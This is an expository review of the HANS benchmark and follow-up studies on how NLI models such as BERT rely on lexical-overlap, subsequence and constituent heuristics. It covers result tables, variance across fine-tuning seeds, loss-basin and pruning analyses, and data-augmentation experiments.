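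HANS has 1,000 pairs in each of its thirty subcases, or 5,000 for each combination of heuristic and correct label. The pairs for each heuristic exclude any that also fall under a narrower heuristic.

The vocabulary controls described earlier rule out two other causes of error, implausible hypotheses and verbs that a model has rarely seen in the required construction. McCoy and colleagues took the core vocabulary from an earlier dataset in which every noun suits every verb, and checked their additions by hand.

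The models assign one of three labels, but HANS has only two, so McCoy and colleagues took each model's most probable label and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". They could instead have added the probabilities of those two labels and compared the sum with the probability of entailment. The two methods disagree if, for example, entailment has a probability of 0.4 and the other labels have 0.3 each. Such cases were rare, because the models almost always gave a single label more than half of the probability.

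A system that picks one of the three MNLI labels at random gets 33% of the entailed pairs and 67% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS right, for an average of 50%.

### What each model can use

| Model | How it processes a sentence | Heuristic its design might favour |
|---|---|---|
| DA (Decomposable Attention) | Matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis, ignoring order | Lexical overlap |
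| ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) | Goes through the words in order, in both directions | Subsequence |
| SPINN (Stack-augmented Parser-Interpreter Neural Network) | Combines words into phrases, following a parse tree | Constituent |
| BERT | Relates all words of both sentences to each other, after pretraining on a large amount of text | None in particular |

The first three models represent popular designs, and BERT was the state of the art on MNLI. The version of SPINN in this test received the parse tree as part of its input, so it didn't have to parse the garden-path sentences itself. For HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote tree templates based on the output of the parser that had processed MNLI. They found this output generally correct on the HANS sentences.

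### Results for each heuristic

All numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: lexical overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: lexical overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
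| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The six HANS groups are the same size, so a model's overall score is the average of its six results. DA and ESIM scored 50%, SPINN 51% and BERT 55%. These scores are close to chance, but the models were not guessing at random, since DA answered "entailment" for about 98% of all pairs, ESIM for about 99%, SPINN for 94% and BERT for 93%.

McCoy and colleagues also trained the models on MNLI with neutral and contradiction merged into one label, to check whether the third label had caused the failures. The models still labeled nearly every pair as entailment. BERT's score on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs fell from 16% to 4%.

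Accuracy on non-entailed pairs can rise simply because a model answers "entailment" less often. A fairer measure is how much more often the model accepts valid hypotheses than invalid ones:

gap = accuracy on entailed pairs + accuracy on non-entailed pairs − 100.

A perfect model has a gap of 100 points. A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of 0, and so, on average, does one that guesses. The results above give these gaps, which may be off by a point because of rounding:

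| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ESIM | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| SPINN | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| BERT | 11 | 3 | 14 |

BERT distinguished valid from invalid hypotheses slightly in the lexical overlap and constituent cases, but hardly at all in the subsequence cases. The nesting of the heuristics doesn't predict this order, because a model that strictly followed the subsequence heuristic would also fail on every constituent pair. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the constructions they chose for the subsequence heuristic may be harder, or that BERT follows a broad heuristic but makes exceptions.

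### Uneven results within each heuristic

The next table lists accuracy on the fifteen subcases where the heuristics are wrong, again in percent.

| Heuristic | Construction | DA | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Subject-object swap | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| | Prepositional phrase | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| | Relative clause | 4 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| | Conjunction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 39 |
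| | Passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subsequence | NP/S | 4 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| | Prepositional phrase on subject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| | Relative clause on subject | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| | MV/RR | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| | NP/Z | 2 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Constituent | Clause under "if" or "unless" | 14 | 2 | 29 | 50 |
| | Main clause beside it | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| | Clause under a verb like "said" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| | Clauses joined by "or" | 1 | 3 | 20 | 1 |
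| | Adverb like "probably" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Five of these subcases account for about 85% of BERT's correct rejections. BERT rejected none of the subject-object swaps. The simple rule from the section on lexical overlap accepts hypotheses that keep the premise's word order and rejects all others. It would have rejected every swap, so BERT wasn't following that rule either.

BERT's 39% on non-entailed conjunctions overstates how well it handled them, because part of that score comes from a general reluctance to accept hypotheses when the premise joins two nouns. In the lexical overlap cases with conjunctions, BERT accepted only 77% of the valid hypotheses, its lowest score on any entailed subcase, and 61% of the invalid ones.

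BERT distinguished more clearly between conditionals and other subordinate clauses. It accepted nearly all clauses under words like "because" but only half of those under "if" and "unless", so it must have used the subordinator. It rejected none of the main clauses, whereas a model that merely searched the premise for "if" would have rejected those too. BERT seems to have connected the subordinator with the clause it introduces, but not with the condition it places on the main clause.

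When the hypothesis was one of two clauses joined by "or" in the premise, SPINN correctly rejected it 20% of the time, compared with 1% for BERT. But SPINN also rejected more valid hypotheses, including 16% of those like "The author read", which follows from "The author read the book".

### How people did on the same pairs

McCoy and colleagues also tested people on HANS, because a model's low score would mean little if people couldn't label the pairs either. They divided the dataset into 114 categories, one for each version of a template and each key word, such as "believed" or "thought". They took 20 pairs from each category and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, for five judgements per pair.

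Each worker judged 57 HANS pairs and 10 controls. In five controls, the hypothesis repeated the premise, and in the other five it was the premise with "not" added. McCoy and colleagues discarded anyone who got even one control wrong, which removed 105 of the 200 workers. The workers they kept had spent an average of 8.9 seconds per example, compared with 4.2 seconds for those they removed.

The remaining 95 workers, the more careful half of the sample, were right 76% of the time. Workers from the same population scored 92% on MNLI in another study, so HANS is harder for people than MNLI. But the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), whereas BERT was right on nearly all the entailed pairs and few of the non-entailed ones.

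A worker who followed the lexical overlap heuristic could still have passed the controls. The heuristic predicts entailment for the repeated sentences and makes no prediction for the negated ones, which contain words that the premise lacks. So the balance between the two labels probably didn't come from the filter removing people who relied on overlap.

Three linguists (two graduate students and a postdoctoral researcher) who had not heard of the project each judged one pair from every category. They scored 97%, which suggests that nearly all the labels are defensible under a strict reading of the task, though that standard differs somewhat from what an ordinary reader would infer.

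### Does a low score show that a model follows a heuristic?

McCoy and colleagues concluded that the models' behavior was "consistent with" the heuristics. Later papers often make the same inference. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses HANS to measure a blind spot in Llama 2 and treats poor performance as a sign that the model is probably using the heuristics.

A model that uses only overlap does fail this way. He et al. built a classifier from hand-made overlap features, and it did not identify a single non-entailed pair in HANS. But a program that always answers "entailment" would get the same result. HANS cannot distinguish the two because every hypothesis consists entirely of words from its premise. It could have included a pair such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The doctor visited the banker", for which the heuristic makes no prediction. If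 a model also answered "entailment" there, something other than full overlap would be causing the error.

The models' MNLI scores show that they don't answer "entailment" for everything, but they might still do so for unfamiliar sentences. HANS sentences are short and describe senators, bankers and judges in situations unlike most of those in MNLI. Rajaee and colleagues found a sharp drop at full overlap on the human-written Stanford corpus, which is some evidence against unfamiliarity as the explanation, especially when combined with BERT's results for entailed pairs and lower overlap.

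| Overlap | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 0.8 to just under 1 | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 0.4 to just under 0.6 | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Above 0 to just under 0.2 | 55.5% | 96.7% |

The photo captions in this corpus also differ from most of MNLI, yet BERT accepted nearly every hypothesis only at full overlap. One full-overlap pair has the premise "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and the hypothesis "The young man is giving the old man a hug". At low overlap, BERT rejected many valid hypotheses. A general tendency to answer "entailment" on unfamiliar text would not produce this pattern. The failure on HANS is therefore not caused only by its templates, although mislabelled pairs may exaggerate the drop at full overlap. Rajaee and colleagues also conclude that HANS covers only a narrow part of the problem because it contains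 no pairs with less than full overlap.

A model's preference for one label can also hide what it has learned. Suppose a model gives every entailed HANS pair a 0.99 probability of entailment and every non-entailed pair 0.90. It scores 50%, because "entailment" is always its most probable label, but with a cutoff of 0.95 it would score 100%. Changing the cutoff could help the other models, but it would not help DA on the pairs from the earlier proof, where two premises have the same words but different labels.

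*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) shows how much a model's preference for one label can affect its HANS score. Its language model answered HANS questions from a prompt, without fine-tuning, and strongly preferred one label. It scored 70.2% with two solved examples in the prompt, 73% when both examples had the label "entailment", and 78.6% with more examples and a shifted cutoff. Some of the last increase may come from what the model learned from the extra examples.

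The preference for "entailment" can also reverse. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) added AMRs, graphs that represent the meaning of a sentence, to the input of fine-tuned models. Without AMRs, the models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs, close to BERT's 93% in 2019. With AMRs added to the text, they answered "non-entailment" for about 87%. Half of the pairs are entailments, so a model that answers "non-entailment" that often can score at most 63% overall. It could still score very well on the non-entailed pairs, and papers often report that score alone as a measure of robustness.

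### How much 30,000 similar pairs are worth

Templates make it easy to generate thousands of examples, but a model may treat them all alike. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured this by training BERT ten times with different random seeds. Let *C*ᵢ be 1 if a model labels pair *i* correctly and 0 otherwise. Over repeated training runs, the variance of accuracy on *N* pairs is

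Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) Σ Var(*C*ᵢ) + (2/*N*²) Σ Cov(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ),

where the second sum covers every two different pairs. If answers to different pairs varied independently, that sum would be zero. On HANS, the first term alone would give a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points, but the actual figure was 1.51. The spread is as large as it would be for a test with

30,000 × (0.10 / 1.51)² ≈ 130

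independent pairs. The same calculation for the 9,815 pairs of the MNLI development set gives about 5,500. Zhou and colleagues found that HANS pairs from the same template tend to be right or wrong together, so a test with 1,000 sentences per subcase is much less precise than its size suggests.

This doesn't undermine the main result, since even a few dozen independent pairs would be enough to distinguish 4% from chance. It matters more for small differences between models, such as that between SPINN's 6% and BERT's 4% on the subsequence cases. Zhou and colleagues still consider such datasets useful if researchers report several runs, and they recommend tests with more varied words and grammar.

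*ConjNLI* (2020), which tests sentences with conjunctions in a wider range of contexts, suggests that variety in the test sentences makes scores more stable. Ten training runs of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, averaged 64.48% with a standard deviation of 0.59 points. The standard deviation would have been 0.49 points if results on individual examples had varied independently.

### Training data or architecture?

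McCoy and colleagues think much of the failure comes from the training examples in MNLI rather than the models' design, mainly because BERT appears to have the grammatical knowledge that HANS requires. Yoav Goldberg had found that the same version of BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires at least telling a subject from an object, yet BERT scored 0% on the subject-object swaps in HANS.

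Fine-tuning could have erased that knowledge, but McCoy and colleagues consider this unlikely because MNLI is so much smaller than the text BERT was pretrained on. They think BERT could still identify subjects and objects, but that MNLI did not clearly show how these affect entailment. In related work on recurrent networks, they had found little evidence that a model trained on the Stanford corpus represented sentence structure, although networks of the same type learned it from tasks that clearly required it. The retraining experiments in the HANS paper also suggest that the problem lies in the training data.

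The training data does not fully explain the models' failures, because SPINN trained on the same pairs as DA and ESIM but rejected more of the invalid subsequence and constituent hypotheses. McCoy and colleagues infer that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics and that SPINN's tree structure lets it use that evidence.

The gaps weaken this argument. In the subsequence cases, SPINN's gap is 2 points, the same as for DA and ESIM, so it rejected more invalid hypotheses only because it rejected more hypotheses of both kinds. The constituent cases support the argument better, since the gap is 4 points for SPINN and 0 for the other two. SPINN accepted 89% of clauses joined by "and" and 80% of those joined by "or", while ESIM accepted 100% and 97%. The design therefore probably made a small difference. However, SPINN also received correct parse trees during the test, unlike the other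 models, so its advantage may come from the extra information.

A later paper, *Improving Natural Language Inference with a Pretrained Parser* (2019), reported a similar result after adding a parser's internal representations to four models, including versions of DA, ESIM and BERT. Accuracy on the two HANS labels became much more balanced, but overall accuracy rose by only 1–3%. The models must therefore have offset most of their gains on invalid hypotheses by wrongly rejecting more valid ones.

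BERT outperformed the other three models, but it differs from them in both design and pretraining data. McCoy and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the extra data explains its better results.

### What the 2019 results imply about newer models

All four models are now old. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns against citing the failures of earlier systems as limits of current ones. He counts the HANS paper among the results that revealed surprising weaknesses in NLP models, but objects to how researchers later use such findings. In a random sample of ten analysis papers on pretrained models from a 2021 conference, five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released after summer 2019. Newer models can behave very differently. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later model with nearly the same architecture,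 reached 96%.

More recent models still make many of the same errors after training on MNLI. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA model fine-tuned on a small part of the corpus correctly labelled 39.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs, and a Qwen model 45.1%. BERT's average in 2019 was 12%. Training that also used plain-language guidance about the task raised the LLaMA model's score to 47.5% and the Qwen model's to 50.3%.

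## A hundred BERT models trained on the same data

The BERT scores in the HANS paper come from one fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning involves chance, because the new output layer starts with random weights and the training pairs come in random order. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (preprint 2019, published 2020), McCoy and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning a hundred times to measure the effect of chance. The models scored almost the same on MNLI, but their accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS ranged from 5% to 55%.

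### What differed between the runs

All hundred models started from the same pretrained BERT and went through the same MNLI training set three times. Only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training pairs differed. The output layer is so small that the models shared more than 99.99% of their starting weights.

The models' accuracy on the MNLI development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and they made mostly the same mistakes. On average, two models agreed on 93.1% of the labels. All hundred were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on 526. If models with 84% accuracy made errors independently, the chance of all hundred labelling a given pair correctly would be 0.84¹⁰⁰, or about three in a hundred million.

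Some of the 526 pairs have doubtful labels, and others require world knowledge, such as the length of a forearm. In the premise of one pair, a man called Ca'daan leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, while in the hypothesis he borrows Whitebelly. The two sentences share most of their words, and McCoy and colleagues take every model's failure on this pair as further evidence of the lexical overlap heuristic.

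On HANS, five of the six groups of examples gave fairly stable results:

| HANS group | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, lexical overlap | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1 |
| Entailed, subsequence | 98% | 100% | 99% | 0 |
| Entailed, constituent | 96% | 100% | 99% | 1 |
| Non-entailed, lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| Non-entailed, subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
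| Non-entailed, constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

A general preference for one label can't explain the spread in the lexical overlap cases. Every model accepted at least 93% of the valid hypotheses in these cases. The model that rejected 55% of the invalid ones accepted the other 45%, so its acceptance rate was at least 48 points higher for valid hypotheses than for invalid ones. For the model that rejected 5%, the difference was at most 3 points.

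### Some constructions vary and others always fail

These are some of the widest and narrowest ranges among the non-entailed subcases:

| Construction | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (lexical overlap) | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Relative clause (lexical overlap) | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Clause under "if" or "unless" | 14% | 70% | 41% |
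| Clause under a verb like "said" | 2% | 42% | 17% |
| NP/S | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Main clause beside "if" or "unless" | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Clauses joined by "or" | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| MV/RR (reduced relative) | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Accuracy varies widely across runs on four of the five lexical overlap constructions, but every run fails on passives. The rule from the section on lexical overlap, which accepts a hypothesis only if it keeps the premise's word order, would produce this pattern. The runs might therefore differ in how much they rely on word order, rather than in how well they identify who did what.

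None of them followed that rule strictly, though. It would reject every *entailed* passive, but every run accepted at least 99% of these. So when given a passive premise, the models accepted both the correct active sentence and its reverse. Whatever the better runs had learned about active sentences did not extend to passives.

### What a single run can establish

BERT's score of 0% on swaps in the HANS paper came from a single training run, and scores vary widely between runs. A researcher who happened to train the best of the hundred models would have reported 66% and might have concluded that BERT distinguishes subjects from objects fairly well. The high scores also support the view in the HANS paper that BERT has the necessary grammatical knowledge, since the same pretrained network sometimes used it after training on the same data.

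Comparisons between training methods need particular care. If each method has a standard deviation of 12 points on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, the difference between single runs of two equally good methods has a standard deviation of 12 × √2, or about 17 points. With *n* runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

12 × √(2/*n*).

Each method needs about 12 runs for a true difference of 10 points to be twice the standard error. On swaps alone, where the standard deviation is 17 points, each needs about 24. One run is enough to show that ordinary fine-tuning fails on the passives.

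Choosing a better checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) does not fix the instability. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of HANS to choose a checkpoint for each of their BERT runs and tested it on the other 20%. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3% compared with choosing by MNLI score, but the standard deviation hardly changed (1.57 and 1.51 points). The smaller RoBERTa and the larger BERT were unstable too. HANS accuracy varied about six times as much as MNLI accuracy for the smaller BERT, about nine times as much for the smaller RoBERTa and about eleven times as much for the larger BERT. For ESIM, it varied only about half as much, probably because a model that accepts nearly everything has little room to vary.

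The variation among the hundred models may understate the role of chance, because they all share one pretraining run. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining would add variation. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions of BERT that differ in their starting weights and the order of the pretraining text. They also cite earlier work in which models from different pretraining runs performed substantially differently on tests including HANS.

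To measure the uncertainty, Sellam and colleagues repeatedly draw random samples of pretraining runs and test examples, both with replacement, and recalculate the average score. The spread of these averages reflects variation from both the runs and the examples. An ordinary significance test on one model resamples only the examples, so it would miss the differences between runs, which cause most of the variation in scores on HANS.

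### Many minima in the loss surface

The training loss assigns a number to every possible setting of BERT's weights. If these numbers are heights in a landscape, training moves downhill until it settles near a local minimum, where any small change to the weights raises the loss. McCoy and colleagues suggest that MNLI's landscape has many minima that are about equally attractive but lead to different answers on HANS. The starting weights and the order of examples would then determine which minimum a run reaches.

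"BERTs of a feather do not generalize together" proposes two remedies: a model with stronger built-in preferences among the possible solutions, and a training set that covers more constructions, so that fewer minima of the training loss correspond to models that mishandle them. The paper also notes that people arrive at similar grammars although they hear very different sentences as children.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this picture on the same hundred models. They took two models with weights *A* and *B*, mixed them in different proportions, and measured the loss *L* of each mixture on MNLI. The height of the barrier between the models is

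max over *α* of [*L*(*αA* + (1 − *α*)*B*) − (*αL*(*A*) + (1 − *α*)*L*(*B*))], with 0 ≤ *α* ≤ 1.

The barrier between two models is high if some mixture of them has a much higher loss than the weighted average of their losses. This formula can miss a bump if the loss dips and then rises again along the line between the models, so Juneja and colleagues used the highest barrier on any segment of the line, which they call the convexity gap. Models without a substantial barrier between them share a basin, a region where the loss curves down towards the same low points.

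The hundred models fell into two basins:

| | Larger basin | Smaller basin |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 88 | 12 |
| Mean accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation on non-entailed lexical overlap | 11.0 | 3.3 |

Models in the smaller basin rejected few invalid lexical overlap hypotheses but tended to do better on the constituent cases. Juneja and colleagues conclude that these models treat sentences as unordered sets of words, while those in the larger basin use some syntax and acquire the constituent heuristic. A model that ignores word order can still react to a word like "if" in the constituent cases, so these results need not conflict with the nesting of the heuristics.

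Basin membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in accuracy. The figures in the table give a variance of 0.88 × 0.12 × (30.1 − 9.6)² ≈ 44 between the basins and an average variance of about 108 within them. How close each model lies to the centre of each group predicts accuracy better than basin membership does, but the models in the larger basin still differ greatly from one another.

Two further experiments support the same conclusion. When Juneja and colleagues trained the output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network, the two groups largely disappeared. Training only that layer has no separate local minima, so the runs begin full fine-tuning with nearly the same weights. Yet the distribution of lexical overlap scores shifted only slightly. RoBERTa models showed no clear groups either, although Zhou and colleagues found that RoBERTa's HANS scores vary a lot.

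Juneja and colleagues also ruled out the sharpness of the minima as a simpler explanation. Sharpness was a poor predictor of accuracy on the lexical overlap cases, although some researchers think that models generalise better from flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, than from sharp ones. Longer training seems unlikely to help models deep inside the worse basin. In a parallel experiment on detecting duplicate questions, models near the boundary sometimes moved towards the better group, but those near the centre of either group stayed there.

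The results also change the original picture, in which the basins were equally good on MNLI and isolated from each other. The basins differ by 0.5 points on MNLI, or about 49 development pairs, and a curved path with nearly constant MNLI loss connects a model in one to a model in the other. Along this path, the loss on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs rises to a peak. So many weight settings do about as well on MNLI as the trained models but worse on HANS. Training often avoids these settings, and the experiment does not show why.

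### Pruning one network to find its parts

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, found similar variation inside a single network. They fine-tuned a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, using five passes through MNLI instead of three. The model rejected 86.7% of the swaps, more than any of the hundred earlier models. The longer training may have helped, since Tu and colleagues also found that accuracy on such pairs keeps improving after average accuracy levels off.

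Bhaskar and colleagues then used pruning to search for subnetworks, smaller sets of components that behave like the whole model. BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one feed-forward layer, which processes each word's vector separately.

1. Each attention head and each feed-forward layer gets a mask value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept).
2. The average output of a component over the training data replaces its actual output when the mask removes it, so the rest of the network still receives typical values.
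3. An optimiser adjusts the masks, but not BERT's weights, to keep the predictions close to those of the full network. A penalty pushes the share of removed components towards a target.
4. At the end, a threshold turns every mask value into 0 or 1.

They ran the search with 12 random seeds for each target. With half the components removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on clauses under "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model. One subnetwork scored 41.4% on swaps but 18.0% on the "if" clauses, while another scored 19.5% and 50.2%. With 70% removed, the subnetworks still scored 74–76% on MNLI but labeled nearly all the invalid HANS hypotheses as entailed.

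Nine attention heads, which Bhaskar and colleagues call the heuristic core, appeared in all 24 of these subnetworks. If 12 subnetworks each kept a random 30% of the 144 heads, the expected number of heads common to all 12 would be 144 × 0.3¹², or less than 0.0001. Some sharing is unsurprising, because the subnetworks all perform the same task. The sparsest subnetworks, which contain few heads besides these nine, score fairly well on MNLI but have almost no success on HANS.

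Four of the nine heads connect occurrences of the same word, such as "doctor", in the premise and the hypothesis. Others connect each word to the one before or after it, and several in the later layers attend to the separator between the sentences. In a BERT model trained to detect duplicate questions, eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, and five of them also belong to the MNLI core. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some heads may already detect repeated words before fine-tuning. That would help explain why a few dozen training examples were enough to give BERT a strong overlap bias in Rajaee and colleagues' experiment.

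### Better generalisation built on the heuristic

A network might improve on HANS by switching from one solution to another. Researchers have used this idea to explain "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, learns a general rule. In this explanation, the network contains two separate subnetworks, and the one with the general rule eventually determines the network's output. Bhaskar and colleagues tested two predictions of this explanation on BERT.

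The nine heads appeared in all of the subnetworks, successful and unsuccessful, which goes against the first prediction, that the two groups share few components. The heads also appeared in subnetworks pruned from a checkpoint just before the model began to improve on HANS.

The second is that the network's effective size falls when the general rule takes over. Effective size is the size of the smallest subnetwork that comes within 3 points of the full model's accuracy on a given test. In grokking it falls because a compact rule replaces many memorised answers. In BERT, the effective size for HANS rose steeply as accuracy improved, because the model needed more heads to handle it, while the size for MNLI stayed about the same.

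Removing heads from the full model gives the most direct evidence. All numbers are percentages of correct answers, and the HANS columns cover only non-entailed pairs.

| Heads removed | MNLI | Swap | Prepositional phrase | Clause under "if" | Clause under a verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
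| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| All three of these core heads | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |

Removing head 0 in layer 4, which belongs to the core, lowered accuracy on swaps by 41 points and hardly affected performance on MNLI. Removing three core heads lowered swap accuracy by 83 points, more than the sum of their separate effects (76). If the core competed with the better solution, removing part of it should have made the model reject more invalid hypotheses.

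To detect that "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor" reverse the roles, a network has to match each noun in the hypothesis with the same noun in the premise before it can compare their roles. Matching alone amounts to the lexical overlap heuristic, and the network can reject the swap if it also makes the comparison. Deleting the attention heads that do the matching would therefore not make a model more robust, because the comparison depends on them.

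This evidence has gaps. Removing the core head in the last row of the table raised accuracy on both kinds of clause, so not every core head supports the better answers. In the two clause columns, removing three heads together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The table also has no entailed HANS pairs, so it cannot show how much of each drop comes from a shift towards answering "entailment".

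### Other models

RoBERTa gave similar but weaker results. It rejected 99.4% of the swaps before pruning. Its half-size subnetworks rejected between 46.0% and 87.0%, although they differed by less than 2 points on MNLI. They shared 11 heads, and the effective size for HANS again rose during training. But removing the most important shared head only lowered accuracy on swaps to 89.8%, so RoBERTa may have several ways to detect repeated words.

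GPT-2, a language model that processes text only from left to right, fits the account less well. Even after ten passes through MNLI, the smallest version exceeded 30% on only one non-entailed subcase, the clauses under "if", where it scored 47.4%. Its sparser subnetworks did better on these clauses, averaging 33.9% at 60% sparsity and 26.9% at 40%, but they also wrongly rejected more valid hypotheses. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have learned shortcuts for contradiction as well as entailment, though a general shift towards answering "non-entailment" would produce much the same results. They also warn that models with seven billion or more parameters may generalise differently.

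A more recent experiment scaled the output of heads instead of removing them. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) identifies heads in Gemma 3 1B IT, a small language model trained to follow instructions, that help process filler-gap dependencies, such as the link between "the banker" and "saw" in "the banker who the tourists saw". Multiplying the output of these heads by 1.5 raised HANS accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%, and multiplying it by 0.8 lowered accuracy to 51.6%. Both changes are in the direction expected if grammatical processing helps overcome the heuristics. But the scores are close to chance and combine both labels, so a small change in how often the model answers "entailment" could also explain the differences.

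## Adding training examples that contradict the heuristics

BERT trained on MNLI alone fails on HANS. In *UNMASK*, it rejected 9.5% of the invalid lexical overlap hypotheses, 1.4% of the subsequence ones and 5.3% of the constituent ones. Two experiments from 2019 and 2020 expanded the training data with pairs that contradict the heuristics, without changing the model or the training method. They help show whether BERT lacks the grammatical knowledge that HANS requires or has it but doesn't use it.

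### Two explanations and their predictions

The first explanation, which Min and colleagues call the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, is that pretraining did not give BERT some of the syntactic information it needs. The second, the Missed Connection Hypothesis, is that BERT extracts this information from a sentence, but MNLI has too few examples to show that entailment depends on it.

| Hypothesis | Examples needed | Effect on constructions missing from the added data |
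|---|---|---|
| Representational Inadequacy | Many, for each construction | Little or none |
| Missed Connection | A few, from one construction | Clear improvement |

Both can be true, since BERT may know some constructions well and others badly.

### Training on all thirty subcases

In 2019, McCoy and colleagues generated another 30,000 pairs from the thirty HANS subcases, none of them identical to a pair in HANS, and added them to the MNLI training set. BERT then scored about 100% on all six groups of HANS examples. ESIM scored at least 99% on each group and SPINN at least 90%.

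DA, which ignores word order, rejected only 26% of the invalid lexical overlap hypotheses. But it correctly labelled 96% of the valid constituent hypotheses and 100% of the invalid ones. This confirms that searching the premise for words like "if" and "said" is enough for the constituent cases.

The added data raised MNLI accuracy by 0.3 points for BERT and ESIM. It lowered DA's accuracy from 72.4% to 66.0% and SPINN's from 67.0% to 63.9%.

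These scores provide little support for either explanation, because every construction in the test also appeared in the training data. ESIM, which lacks BERT's pretraining, did as well as BERT, so 1,000 examples per subcase are enough to teach a network these templates even if it starts with little knowledge of grammar.

### Withholding some of the subcases

To find out whether the models had only memorised templates, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times for each model. Each time they left six subcases out of the added data and tested the model on those six. The table shows BERT's results for constructions where they left out both the valid and the invalid version in the same run. The last column gives the gap used earlier, which is the sum of the two accuracies minus 100.

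| Construction | Invalid, MNLI only | Invalid, withheld | Valid, withheld | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (lexical overlap) | 25% | 97% | 100% | 97 |
| Relative clause (lexical overlap) | 18% | 84% | 100% | 84 |
| "Probably" / "certainly" | 8% | 84% | 96% | 80 |
| Clauses joined by "or" / "and" | 1% | 44% | 100% | 44 |
| Clause under "said" / "remembered" | 22% | 98% | 43% | 41 |
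| Main clause beside "unless" / "although" | 0% | 17% | 97% | 14 |
| Clause under "unless" / "because" | 50% | 100% | 3% | 3 |

The perfect score on clauses under "unless" is misleading. BERT also rejected 97% of the clauses under "because", all of which it had accepted after training on MNLI alone. Training on the added data made it reject subordinate clauses in general, and it lost its partial ability to distinguish the two cases.

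Although BERT had seen no HANS-like pairs with "probably" or "certainly", it successfully distinguished the two kinds of adverb. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the other constituent cases had taught it to use the meaning of such words instead of treating every clause as entailed.

The clearest evidence for a missed connection comes from sentences with a relative clause on the subject. For premises like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", BERT rejected 93% of hypotheses like "The senator saw the actor", up from 1% without the added examples. In that run, the only HANS-like training pairs with a full relative clause had hypotheses that followed from the premise. BERT can't have learned to reject hypotheses from those pairs, so it probably generalized from similar sentences, such as "The managers near the scientist resigned". Transfer from relative clauses to prepositional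 phrases was weaker. When another run withheld the prepositional phrases and kept the relative clauses, BERT rejected 39% of the invalid hypotheses.

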